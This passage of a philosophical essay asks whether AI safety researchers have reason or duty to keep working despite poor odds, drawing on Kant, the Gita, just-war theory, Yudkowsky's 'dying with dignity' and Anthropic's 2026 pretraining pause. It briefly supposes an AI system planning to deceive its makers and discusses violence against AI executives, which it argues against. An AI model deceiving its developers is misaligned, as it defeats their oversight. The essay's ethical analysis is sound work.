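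In an article for the World Economic Forum (2020), Ord concedes that humanity "is not a coherent agent". Sandberg agrees that humanity has little control over its collective actions, because no authority governs the world's states. But he argues that a group can have virtues that its members lack. Scientific institutions can weed out mistakes even though individual scientists are biased. He says humanity also became greener when scientists noticed environmental risks, activists publicised them and governments responded with laws and treaties.

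If we use Ord's idea to diagnose humanity's failings, it gives us reason to prefer useful work to gestures. If humanity is reckless because companies release AI systems that nobody has tested properly, the remedy is to test them. A declaration that humanity takes extinction seriously would make humanity more prudent only if people then behaved differently.

The idea offers less to someone who expects to fail. Sandberg describes an account of group virtue, based on the work of the philosopher Miranda Fricker, that requires members to commit themselves to a good end and reliably achieve it. By that standard, a humanity that tried hard to survive and died out would not have been prudent. Another account requires only that the group tend to behave in the right way. Even then, a few thousand worried researchers don't make eight billion people prudent, and their best reason for working is that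 people may die.

### Does a wise person give up?

Someone could accept all of this and still say that a good person would abandon a cause she expects to lose. Practical wisdom is a virtue too, and a wise person does not waste her efforts. On this view, a researcher who spends ten years on a cause that will probably fail is stubborn, and people who praise her perseverance are wrong to see it as a virtue.

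The objection is right about work that cannot help. Aristotle says that people deliberate about what their own efforts could bring about, and that they give up the search when they find a necessary step is impossible, such as getting money they need. "But if a thing appears possible we try to do it", he adds, and he does not say that it must appear likely. He thinks people deliberate most where the outcome is unclear, and more about navigation than gymnastics because the methods of navigation are less exactly worked out. He also counts what our friends could do as possible for us, which matters to a researcher who has no hope of solving the problem alone.

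Failing is also different from wasting effort. The volunteer who searches for the missing hiker has not wasted her night if he dies, but she would have wasted it if she had ignored another lost hiker she could easily have reached. A wise researcher will likewise compare her project with other work she could do and consider how it affects her health and her children. Two equally wise people could agree that the chance of success is 3% and still choose differently, because one has a sick son at home or a rare skill that the field needs.

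If the researcher learns that her project is useless, then, she can't justify continuing by saying that a good person never quits. It is also hard to find a rule for choosing among dangers. Sandberg points out that people who study risks to humanity have to weigh different kinds of evidence, work with colleagues who disagree with them and act while they are still uncertain. He thinks this sounds much like practical wisdom. That is a fair description of what they need, but it doesn't settle which risk they should work on.

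Whether an act is wasteful also depends on its aim. Adams complains that most modern ethical theories offer nothing to helpless people, although everyone begins and ends life helpless. If the researcher learned that nobody could prevent the catastrophe, she would waste her time by continuing to look for a way. She would not waste it by sitting with a frightened friend, because she would be there to keep him company, without expecting to save him. Until she learns that prevention is impossible, she can look for a way during the day and keep him company in the evenings.

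## Duties that may hold when success is unlikely

A wise person may leave one cause for a better one, but she is not free to leave work she owes to somebody. If the researcher has a duty to work on AI safety, poor odds may or may not excuse her, depending on where the duty comes from and what it requires.

### Kant on effort that achieves nothing

Kant argues in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that only a good will is good without limitation. Intelligence, courage and persistence can do great harm in a bad person, so he would not praise the researcher merely for refusing to quit. A good will is good because of what it wills, not because of what it accomplishes. Kant imagines someone who tries as hard as she can but achieves nothing, because bad luck or a "stepmotherly nature" has left her without the means. He says her good will would still shine like a jewel, and its usefulness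 would be only the setting that makes the jewel easier to handle.

He adds in brackets that this will must be not a mere wish but "the summoning up of all the means insofar as they are in our control". A researcher who hopes for the best and spends her afternoons reading about doom does not meet this condition. Neither does one who keeps running a comfortable experiment when she knows of a better one, because she has left a means unused. Anyone who meets the condition has therefore been trying to get the result.

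Kant's explanation of what makes a will valuable does not establish what anyone should do with hers. A nurse or a farmer could have a will just as good as the researcher's. Showing that she should work on AI safety in particular would require a duty to do that work. Kant thought that people have a duty to help others, but he called it *imperfect*, meaning that it leaves them some choice about whom to help and how much. (The duty not to make lying promises is *perfect* and leaves no such choice.) Unlike the Stoics, he did not treat results as indifferent, since he thought that morality requires us to care about other people's happiness.

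Section 87 of Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790) describes what failure might do to a good person. Kant imagines a righteous man, such as the philosopher Spinoza, who is convinced that there is no God and no afterlife. He wants no reward for obeying the moral law. He wants to bring about the good it directs him towards, but his powers are limited and nature helps him only by accident. Deceit and violence surround him. The other honest people he meets suffer poverty, disease and early death just as animals do, until everyone, honest or not, ends up in one wide grave.

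Kant thinks this man must either give up as impossible the end that morality sets him, which will weaken his respect for the moral law, or assume that a moral author of the world exists who makes that end possible. Kant offers this as an assumption that a good person needs in order to act, not as a proof that God exists.

Kant thinks duty still binds people who have lost hope. In the same section, he writes that a believer has very little inner morality if he thinks he would be free of every obligation once he became convinced there was no God. The righteous man can still keep his promises and tell the truth, but he can't easily go on pursuing an end that he believes nobody can reach. Kant expects this difficulty to weaken the man's commitment to everything else. Kant supports this psychological prediction only with his portrait of the man, and his own example counts against it a little,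 since Spinoza had a reputation for living decently to the end.

The researcher is in a better position than Kant's righteous man because she thinks human survival is unlikely but not impossible, so she can pursue it without assuming that anything guarantees it. Boaz Barak advises living on the assumption that one will be OK, which would be a secular version of Kant's remedy, but she cannot assume this given her own forecast.

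### The Gita on the fruits of action

At the start of the Bhagavad Gita, Arjuna sees his relatives and teachers in the opposing army and lowers his bow, saying that no kingdom is worth killing them for. His charioteer Krishna, a god in human form, tells him to fight. In verse 2.47, Krishna says that Arjuna has a right to act but never to the results of his actions, and that he should neither act for the sake of those results nor become attached to inaction.

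The warning against inaction matters to anyone whose cause is probably lost, because it means that "the result is not mine" doesn't justify "I may as well stop". Kant would agree with that much, but he expects a person to adopt ends, such as the happiness of others, and to use every means of achieving them, whereas in the verse Krishna tells Arjuna not to be moved by results. In the next chapter, Krishna says that wise people act without attachment in order to hold the world together. This suggests a milder reading, on which Arjuna should give up any personal stake in the results but may still care what happens to the world. The researcher could follow that advice by giving up the need to be the person who prevents the catastrophe, while still trying to prevent it.

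Arjuna also has the advantage of belonging to the warrior class, which the poem takes to give him a duty to fight in a just war, much as Epictetus thought that Priscus's seat in the Senate gave him a duty to attend. No such class exists for AI safety researchers, so she has to work out whether the job is hers at all. Arjuna's cause also isn't lost, since Krishna later tells him that the enemy's warriors are as good as dead.

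Arjuna objects to the war because of the harm that victory would cause, which makes verse 2.47 risky to apply to other cases. Its instruction to stop thinking about results could lead someone to dismiss a good objection as easily as a bad one. An engineer could recite the verse while building a system that she has good reason to fear. Detachment is safe only for someone who has already established that the action is right, which requires considering what the action will do.

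### When a duty to try runs out

Philosophers often credit Kant with the principle that *ought implies can*, meaning that a person has a duty to do something only if she is able to do it. What the principle excuses depends on what the duty requires. A borrower has to repay the bank, and an honest effort does not settle the debt. A surgeon owes her patient careful treatment, so she can fulfill her duty even if he dies. French lawyers call the borrower's debt an obligation of result and the surgeon's duty an obligation of means, which is the only kind the researcher can have.

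Even that obligation ends once she knows success is impossible, because she can then only go through the motions of trying. It may also lapse much earlier, when the chance of success becomes too small to justify the burden of trying.

Suppose a man's boat has sunk and he will drown unless a stranger on the shore reaches him in her own boat. She would be in no danger, but she would lose a day's work. If she has a 50% chance of reaching him in time, she plainly ought to go. At 1%, most people would probably still expect her to go, since his life is at stake and she would give up only a day. At 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000, it is hard to believe that she does wrong by staying ashore.

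On average, such trips would save one life for every two days of work if the chance of success is 50%, every hundred days if it is 1%, and every hundred thousand days if it is 0.001%. A hundred thousand working days is about four hundred years, or ten full careers. Ten people who spent their careers in almost any branch of medicine could expect to save more than one life.

The stranger may stay ashore at the longest odds because rowing out would be too great a sacrifice for so small a chance of success. "Ought implies can" does not explain this, since she is able to row out at all three odds. A duty of rescue therefore depends partly on results, but it differs from a consequentialist's rule because it usually does not require very large sacrifices. If she were going to lose both legs on the trip, most people would call going heroic but not required, even with a 50% chance of success.

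Whether the duty still holds also depends on the rescuer's role and on whether she caused the danger. A lifeguard should go out at odds that would excuse a passer-by, because she has taken on the job. Someone who carelessly sank the man's boat should be willing to sacrifice more, or to try with a smaller chance of success, than either of them.

If a researcher's career working against a threat to all of humanity raised the chance of survival by 0.001 percentage points, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Adding up everyone's gains therefore gives her a stronger duty than the stranger has at 50%. Some philosophers hold instead that we should consider each person's claim separately. Her career would improve each person's prospects by only one part in 100,000, which seems too little to require a career of her. But a water company could not excuse a fault that kills one in every 100,000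 customers by pointing out how small the risk was to each of them. Adding up the gains seems right here, though it makes her duty depend on a probability that nobody can measure.

### Fighting back without hope

Just-war theorists have traditionally said that a state may go to war only if it has a reasonable prospect of success, since otherwise people die for nothing. Lang doubts this in *Against the Odds*, an essay for the Blog of the APA (2024). He imagines a powerful state invading a small and peaceful neighbour. He says it may be unwise for the neighbour to resist, but asks why it would be immoral. If a stronger man cornered a weaker one to beat him up, we would cheer the weaker man on for standing up to him. Lang's real example is Ukraine, which had a legal right to resist when Russia invaded in February 2022. Many observers then wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

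Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, argues that a person may defend herself even at poor odds, but a government needs a reasonable prospect of success to go to war because it has authority over its citizens and responsibility for them. The same difference bears on AI safety. A researcher may spend her own years on a long shot. A director who persuades fifty graduates to give up other careers for the same long shot is in a position more like a government's, and owes them an honest account of the odds.

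The philosopher Daniel Statman raised the problem for individuals in a 2008 article, which Hereth (2022) quotes at length in *Honorable Survivors*. If harming an attacker in self-defence is justified only when it is likely to avert the threat, victims who can't save themselves would have to submit. In April 1943, Jews in the Warsaw Ghetto took up arms against their deportation to the Treblinka death camp. Statman writes that they knew they were almost certainly doomed, and that one of their leaders called the uprising a struggle for "three lines in history". Under a strict success condition, they could not have justified killing German soldiers as self-defence, a conclusion Statman finds shocking. He answers that they were defending their honour rather than their lives. By fighting, they showed that they were not objects for others to trample on, and he argues that this kind of resistance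 always achieves its goal.

Bowen points out in *Necessity and Liability* that a victim may usually harm an attacker only if no gentler means would work. Someone who appeals to honour must therefore show why violence affirms it better than a harmless act would. Hereth turns this into a dilemma. If people who do not fight back lose their honour, the theory is insulting to rape victims who did not resist and Jews who went to Treblinka without a struggle. If they keep their honour, the fighters did not need violence to preserve theirs. Hereth agrees with Statman that the uprising was not wrong and rejects only his explanation of why.

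Other explanations also face objections. The philosopher Helen Frowe thinks an attacker can lose his right against being harmed even when harming him is unnecessary. Bowen replies that nobody forfeits a right against pointless suffering. In *Against Moral Taint* (2021), Benbaji and Statman argue that an explanation based on justice also has unacceptable results. People are more confident that the fighters were justified than they are in any theory about why.

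These philosophers ask when someone may harm an attacker. The researcher's experiments harm nobody, so she may run them even with no prospect of success. The success condition would matter to someone considering sabotage or violence against an AI company, because poor odds would make those acts even harder to defend.

Honour is also a weak reason for her to keep working. The Nazis treated their victims with contempt, and the fighters had reason to answer it, but a catastrophe that began as an engineering mistake would not be an act of contempt. If resistance always preserves honour, she could preserve hers with a bad experiment as well as with a good one. Hereth's objection also applies here, since a colleague who leaves the field to spend more time with her children has not disgraced herself.

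### What an AI researcher might owe

Some duties in AI work hardly depend on the chance of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose an engineer thinks a system will probably kill a great many people, and her manager asks her to speed up its training. She should refuse even if a colleague will do the job tomorrow. Likewise, a soldier should refuse to join a firing squad that is about to shoot an innocent man, even though the other nine soldiers will kill him anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky also tells people to keep their ethics when they expect to lose. The engineer's duty does depend on how likely the system is to do harm. If she thought the chance was one in a billion, she would have no reason to refuse.

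The duty not to harm people can require someone to accept worse odds. *The Limits of Self-Defense* describes a victim who can be certain of escaping her attackers only by a method that would also kill an innocent bystander. She has to choose a less certain defence that spares him. Likewise, a safety researcher may not test a dangerous system on hospital patients without their knowledge just because the results would help her. Some people would relax this rule if humanity's survival depended on one such test, but the researcher will hardly ever be able to know that it does.

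The duty to be honest does not depend on the odds of success either. If the researcher thinks her company should stop but, to keep her influence, tells the public that its plan is sound, she wrongs her listeners even if she later uses that influence well. Someone who judged the lie only by its effects would have to learn what they were before deciding whether it was wrong.

A duty to warn is somewhat different, since it requires an audience that can use the warning, even if they can't avert the danger. A doctor tells a dying patient the truth so that he can decide how to spend his last months, and the researcher may owe people her honest forecast for the same reason. But once a legislative committee has heard and understood her argument several times, she can stop repeating it until she has something new to say.

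If she helped to invent a method that made dangerous systems possible, she may also owe repair. Like the person who sank the boat, she should keep trying even when the odds are poor enough to excuse a bystander. How much she owes depends on how much she contributed and what she could have known. People who can't undo a harm normally apologise or pay compensation, but extinction would leave nobody to accept either, so she has to make any repair beforehand. That gives her a reason to act soon, but it doesn't make a useless project worth doing. She might do more to repair the harm by publishing what she knows about the method's faults.

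Rare skills create a duty that depends much more on results. In *Groundwork*, Kant describes a comfortable man who would rather enjoy himself than develop a talent that could serve all sorts of aims. Kant thinks he is wrong to let it go to waste, because no rational person could want everyone to neglect their abilities. But this doesn't establish which aim the talent should serve. If only a few hundred people understand deception in AI systems, the researcher is hard to replace, which matters because her absence would lower the chance of success. If her skills could not change that chance but could improve cancer screening, the same duty would require her to work on screening instead.

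At the worst odds, her only remaining duties are therefore to build nothing dangerous and to tell the truth when people ask, and she could fulfil both from a beach. Her skill and past involvement can give her a duty to stay in the laboratory, but only while she has some real prospect of helping.

### A six-week delay

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model, the first stage of building it, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The company had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and it wanted time to make the model behave as intended and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no safety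 incident had prompted the decision. He also said that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) does not treat safety as a lost cause. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and that it can be very small if they choose well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, he had argued that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He opposes a complete stop because he wants the benefits of AI and does not want authoritarian states to build it first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

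In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of the delay for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues.

Someone who believes in a duty of restraint would not be troubled by that number. A pilot who finds a fault in her engine should stay on the ground, even if her passengers will then board another airline's plane that is no safer. On this view, Anthropic was right to wait if its safeguards fell short in November, but they must be good enough when training starts. If it begins in January with the same weaknesses, it will have waited six weeks without doing its duty.

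Kant would also ask about the motive, since he thought an act that merely conforms to the moral law is right only by luck. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was "safety-washing" and Anthropic was simply moving on to a later stage of work on models it had already pretrained. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish it, but the rise doesn't prove anything about its motives. Outsiders will learn more if keeping to its standard ever visibly harms the company.

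Under a stricter duty, the delay would be too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He says that slowing to 50 would not be enough, and that Amodei's latest offer is more like slowing to 85. If building these systems exposes billions of people to a serious risk they never accepted, a duty not to harm them would require Anthropic to stop. Amodei's reply that others would build AI anyway is about consequences and would not remove that duty, just as a pilot could not defend flying a faulty plane by saying that her rivals fly worse ones.

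Rivals matter a great deal to someone who judges the step by its effects. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic races, it induces others to race too, so its participation may be lowering both percentages.

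A delay of two or three days matters more than it sounds. If a catastrophe were going to kill all eight billion people, delaying it by two and a half days would give them about 55 million more years of life in total, although patients would also wait that much longer for any cures that AI might bring. Lifland's figure also leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves with the six weeks. Preventing a theft through better security, or leading other companies to follow its example, could matter far more than the delay itself.

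A person who reasons this way would also compare the step with its alternatives. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power away from capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. That is about ten times the delay estimated for the 14-day wait, so someone who cared only about buying time would campaign for the cap while still welcoming the wait.

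If Anthropic's safeguards still fell short in January and a more reckless rival was about to overtake it, the duty of restraint would require Anthropic to keep waiting, but someone weighing the effects might conclude that it should start training without fixing the faults.

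## Yudkowsky's "dying with dignity" and the odds of survival

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that people who expect AI to kill everyone should adopt a new goal of helping humanity die with dignity. He defined dignity by humanity's chance of survival, so his reason for working is based on results, even though the phrase sounds like an appeal to honour of the kind Statman made on behalf of the Warsaw fighters.

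Yudkowsky believed that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, which is how to make a very capable AI system pursue what people want, or even try very hard. His own institute had failed to solve it. He imagined that Chris Olah's research into what happens inside AI models might one day let somebody at the AI company DeepMind warn that a system could be planning to deceive its makers. The managers would ask what to do, nobody would know, and the managers would carry on because the warning was uncertain and rivals were close behind. He thought that if the leading companies did stop, another would destroy the world about a year later.

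Such a forecast makes it hard to keep working, because "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%". Yudkowsky therefore advised people to pursue a goal they could achieve, which was to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He thought it would be more dignified if somebody understood the danger and warned of it than if humanity walked into it unaware. He was sad that humanity looked set to fail, but he wasn't sad that his institute had tried to prevent it, because otherwise people might have died wondering whether a serious effort would have saved them.

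Up to this point, Yudkowsky could be praising Priscus's conduct in the Senate. He then measures dignity by the log odds of humanity's survival, so that a project earns one point, or *bit*, by doubling the odds. Under this definition, a warning is dignified only if it might help people survive. If the researcher knew that nobody would ever act on her warning, she would earn no points by giving it, although many people would admire her for speaking up. When an imaginary questioner asks whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, Yudkowsky asks how that would increase the log odds. He does promise that anyone who gains humanity one point will die with a hundred points of her own. Pride in those points may motivate her, but her work is still justified by its effect on the odds.

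The date made many readers wonder whether he meant it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares endorsed that the post contained two jokes and was otherwise sincere, though figures like "0%" were not exact. One joke was the title, which announced death with dignity as the institute's new strategy. The institute had no such policy and had not given up on reducing the risk. The other was the last answer, in which Yudkowsky tells a hopeful reader that of course the whole thing is an April Fool's joke. Not everyone at the institute shared his forecast. Of the five researchers there who had answered Bensinger's survey a year earlier, three put the chance of failure at 66% or 70% and two put it at 96% or more.

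The closing joke fits badly with the post's own advice to speak the truth to the end. Yudkowsky meant it to let readers who might otherwise panic decide that the post wasn't serious, but anyone who did so would have been misled about what he believed.

### Counting in doublings

If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the odds of survival are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are *L* = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. The slope of probability against log odds is d*p*/d*L* = *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.001 when *p* is 0.1%. A small increase in log odds therefore adds about 250 times as much probability at 50% as at 0.1%. Doubling the odds raises the probability from *p* to 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which adds about 0.1 percentage points from 0.1%, 1 point from 1% and 16.7 points from 50%.

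Measuring progress in bits can help optimists and pessimists agree about a piece of research. One commenter imagined a breakthrough that cut their own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. In percentage points, the commenter would see ten times as much progress as Yudkowsky, but both would think that the odds of survival had roughly doubled.

A simple model shows why they might agree. Suppose that researchers succeed if the quality of their work exceeds some unknown threshold. Let *q* be the quality they expect to reach and *t* the threshold, and suppose that the uncertainty about the result follows a logistic distribution with spread *s*. The log odds of success are then (*q* − *t*)/*s*, so each extra unit of quality adds 1/*s*, wherever the threshold lies. The pessimist thinks that the threshold is further away, but she can agree with the optimist about how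 far the work has come. (If the uncertainty followed a bell curve instead, the gain in log odds would depend on the distance.)

Bits also add up, and ten doublings of the odds would take humanity's chance from 0.1% to just over 50%. The first adds a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds nearly 17 points, but the last could not add that much without the others. The researcher's forecast should already include the work she expects from other people. If she could foresee that they would supply nine doublings, it should be about 34%. If it is 0.1% after she has allowed for everything that others might do, doubling the odds can add no more than 0.1 points, even though any later gains would build on her work.

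The value of a bit therefore depends on the starting odds. Among eight billion people, doubling the odds of survival saves about 8 million lives in expectation if the chance starts at 0.1%, and 1.3 billion if it starts at 50%. Yudkowsky seems to accept this. He says he fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought the odds were near even, and now allows himself to try a little less hard. If every bit were worth the same, worse odds alone would have given him no reason to slow down.

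If the researcher first works out the overall chance of survival under each of two acts, she will rank them the same way by log odds as by probability, because log odds rise whenever probability rises. The rankings can differ if she instead works out the dignity points for each possible outcome of a gamble and then averages them.

Suppose that the chance of survival is 0.1%. She can either double the odds for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of multiplying them by 8 and dividing them by 4. The sure doubling earns one bit. The gamble gains three bits or loses two, an average of half a bit, but it gives humanity a 0.41% chance of survival overall, against 0.20% for the sure doubling. If she chose the option with the higher average in bits, she would give up about 17 million lives in expectation. Starting from even odds, the sure doubling would be better, with a 67% chance of survival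 against 54%.

Averaging bits can also make ignorance look valuable, as another commenter noticed. Suppose the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, for an overall chance of 0.55%. Finding out which it is harms nobody, but it lowers the average log odds by about 0.8 bits. Someone who wanted the highest average would therefore choose not to know, and Yudkowsky would be unlikely to call that dignified.

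A reply in the same discussion compared the measure to a gambler's rule. A gambler who stakes all her money on a 51% chance of doubling it gains 2% on average, but if she does this ten times, she has a 99.9% chance of going broke. She does better to bet a fraction of her money each time. Similarly, people who expect many more chances to improve the odds may do well to collect small, steady gains rather than risk everything. This is a sensible rule of thumb for reaching a high probability of survival, but someone with only one choice left should compare the probabilities directly.

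### Betting on a lucky assumption

Suppose the researcher has a clever scheme that her critics think is almost sure to fail. She might decide to act as if it will work, reasoning that if the critics are right, everyone will die anyway. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who does this is no longer planning for the real world, but for an imagined one that is easier to save.

Her reasoning would be sound if nothing else she could do would help in the cases where her scheme fails. But suppose the scheme depends on an assumption that has a 1% chance of being true, and gives humanity a 50% chance of survival if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. Less exciting work would give a 1% chance either way. Her scheme then gives a 0.5% chance overall, half as good as the ordinary work, but it looks fifty times better if she takes the assumption for granted.

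Yudkowsky expects that if humanity survives, it will be thanks to unpredicted good luck and to people who still had the skills and resources to take advantage of it. Anyone who has staked everything on one particular piece of luck will have nothing left to use on another. He also warns that people rarely stop at assuming one piece of luck, because they are tempted to assume another each time they encounter an unwelcome fact. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.03% chance of being real.

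Yudkowsky also distrusts the estimates. He says that in a field this unfamiliar, a plan that looks certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance, and a plan that seems to have a 40% chance has none. The zero chance is an exaggeration, but people are poor judges of schemes they have just thought of. He adds that desperate schemes often do harm.

*MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* presents the proposal as a way for people to change their goal instead of their beliefs. Someone who can't bear to work for an unlikely result could persuade herself that it is likely, or she could make it her goal to raise the odds. The false belief would do more damage, because she would draw other conclusions from it. That seems right. The new goal is also very close to the old one, since whatever makes survival more likely serves both. The main change is that she can now succeed at something even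 if humanity dies out, which is also what Sabien gained by planning to do his best.

### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked his slogan. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an *out* is a card or a mistake by the opponent that would let a losing player win. A player who is far behind gains nothing by losing more slowly. She should work out what could still save her, however unlikely, and play so that she can use it if it comes.

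Ladish finds the phrase "dying with dignity" depressing. It makes him think of terminally ill patients who have accepted death, and when he searched for it, he found pages about patients who choose to end their lives. He wants to keep hoping for a good future while admitting that the odds are poor, as a good player does. He also mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. But at least two readers of the 2022 post wrote that it had persuaded them to work on alignment. These anecdotes suggest that the best slogan depends on the person.

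A card player knows what is in her deck, but commenters on Ladish's post objected that nobody has such a list for AI. They added that someone who bets everything on the outs she can see may ruin others she hasn't noticed. One unnoticed out may be that the situation is less bad than she thinks, in which case ordinary careful work would serve her better than a long shot. Ladish agreed that people don't know their outs, and said playing to them might mean spending most of one's time looking for them.

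Another commenter pointed out that a card player only has to care about winning, since even the ugliest win is better than the best defeat. In life, a drastic measure that improved humanity's chances by two percentage points might be worth a great deal of suffering, while one that improved them by 0.02 points might not be. A person who thinks only about her remaining ways to win may never ask whether the improvement is worth the suffering.

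Ruby (2025), in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them*, worries that Ladish's slogan encourages people to look for a complete plan for victory. Many useful contributions, such as better tools for understanding AI models or a conversation with a government, are only parts of a plan. Ruby also doubts that many people can stay motivated by a result they think very unlikely. Ladish's player may really be aiming to play to her outs as well as she can, which Ruby calls "dignity points by another name".

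Ruby quotes another LessWrong writer, TurnTrout, who objects that looking for a dignified plan is different from looking for a plan that will get one's mother out of a locked vault. Ruby answers that the two differ only for people who are bad at making dignified plans. Ruby is right by Yudkowsky's definition, because the most dignified plan is the one most likely to open the vault. But someone who takes "dignified" in its ordinary sense may stop looking once she finds a plan that looks respectable. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that people who aim to try their best are satisfied too soon.

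The best defence of the word "dignity" came from a commenter on Ladish's post. When every plan seems to have a 0% chance of saving the world, people can't tell which has the better chance, but they may still be able to tell which is more dignified. The commenter compared this to programming, where someone who doesn't know where the bugs are can still tidy up the code. This works only if "dignified" means acting sanely and caring whether people survive. If it means not making a fuss, people will choose the wrong plans.

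Nobody has tested whether the plans that seem dignified are the ones that help. An experienced engineer can often see which of two bridges is more carefully designed without knowing how likely either is to collapse. But engineers learned to do this from bridges that fell down, and no one has had the chance to learn from extinctions in the same way. The researcher can probably trust her sense of whether an experiment is sloppy or a report is honest, because her field has plenty of experience with both. To find out whether an honest, careful project could also help prevent a catastrophe, she has to ask what somebody would do with its results.

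### Ethics when there is little hope

Yudkowsky argues in the 2022 post that if nearly everyone is going to die, people have less reason than ever to lie, steal or do worse, though a desperate person might think she has nothing to lose. In his view, people might debate whether to break their principles to save the world, but it makes no sense to break them and have everyone die anyway.

He also thinks that people overlook most of the harm done by acting badly. If asked to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, some people think at once of the chance of getting caught, the cost to the bank's insurers and what would happen if others did the same, while others notice only the poor people it would help. He says that the second group should not try to be consequentialists and should rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. Lying to keep people calm does similar harm that is easy to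 overlook. If good people lie, others can no longer rely on what they say, and people will be unable to work together when some real hope appears.

Yudkowsky says that he will do nothing extreme and unethical "unless it would really actually save the world", and then says that no such acts exist. Because he allows that exception, he is not describing a strict duty, and his promise is only as reliable as his judgment that no such act would work.

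An example shows why that judgment matters so much. A drastic scheme might have a 1% chance of multiplying the odds of survival by 1,000 and a 99% chance of halving them. If humanity starts with a 50% chance of survival, the scheme reduces it to 34%, and nobody should try it. If humanity starts with a 0.1% chance, the same scheme raises it to 0.55%. So people who worry that a desperate consequentialist will take wild risks are right that the calculation can favor such risks.

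But that result depends on the scheme having a 1% chance of success. If the chance is actually 0.01%, the scheme cuts humanity's chances nearly in half. It needs a chance of more than about one in a thousand to improve on doing nothing, and a frightened person can't tell whether an untested scheme's chance is that high. The calculation also leaves out anyone the scheme would hurt along the way. Yudkowsky's distrust of clever plans is therefore a good reason for a desperate person to keep to ordinary morality, even if she thinks only results matter.

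In early April 2026, a man threw a burning bottle of kerosene at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Nobody was hurt, according to RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece that blames the people who warn of AI doom. A critic in Dossier argued that a consistent utilitarian who gives extinction even a modest probability will eventually find extreme acts justified. The critic added that the movement's prominent figures had condemned the violence but had not explained when, on their own reasoning, peaceful methods would stop being enough.

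Within days of the attack, Yudkowsky (2026) argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that unlawful violence cannot prevent the catastrophe, however desperate people are. He compares it to a parent who is certain that her child has cancer but still can't cure it by killing puppies. If one executive or researcher stopped working, another would take over, and if one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips. A datacentre abroad is as dangerous as one nearby, so only a ban that applies everywhere would work. He also says that nonviolent movements succeed more often, at least where the police function, and that violence loses a movement the sympathy of the public and politicians.

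Commenters disputed parts of this. One thought the comparison with puppies would not persuade an attacker, because he believes his target is helping to cause the danger. Another pointed to violent revolutions that succeeded, and suspected that successful movements hide their violence afterwards. A third had reviewed the research on protests and was 80% confident that violent ones don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do. The evidence seems to favour Yudkowsky, although studies of protests are only a rough guide to a single attack on a man's house.

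Yudkowsky wants a treaty under which governments would gather the specialised chips for training and running large AI models into supervised datacentres. If a country refused to shut down an illegal datacentre, he thinks other states should be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons, even if that country had nuclear weapons. He distinguishes this from violence by individuals because people can learn what the law forbids and avoid its force by obeying, whereas nobody can predict or avoid a stranger with a firebomb. One commenter replied that governments can be unpredictable too.

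Yudkowsky's argument against private violence will persuade only people who agree with him about what works. A duty not to harm people would give an attacker who disagreed another reason to stop. Altman has a right not to have his house set on fire, whether or not the fire would slow down AI.

### Deciding to stay sane

When Yudkowsky wrote in December 2025 that going mad would be beneath his dignity, he meant something much closer to ordinary self-respect than to log odds of survival. In the same post, he says he also stays sane simply by deciding to. He compares this to a trick he occasionally uses when he has trouble getting up, in which he pictures himself getting out of bed in a few seconds and lets the picture turn into movement.

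The picture feels like a prediction, but Yudkowsky treats it as a plan. He also avoids rehearsing the thought that he will fall apart as the danger gets closer, since he thinks people sometimes behave badly under stress because they expected to. He insists that he is not talking himself into a convenient belief about the future. This is consistent with his 2022 advice not to pretend that a scheme will work.

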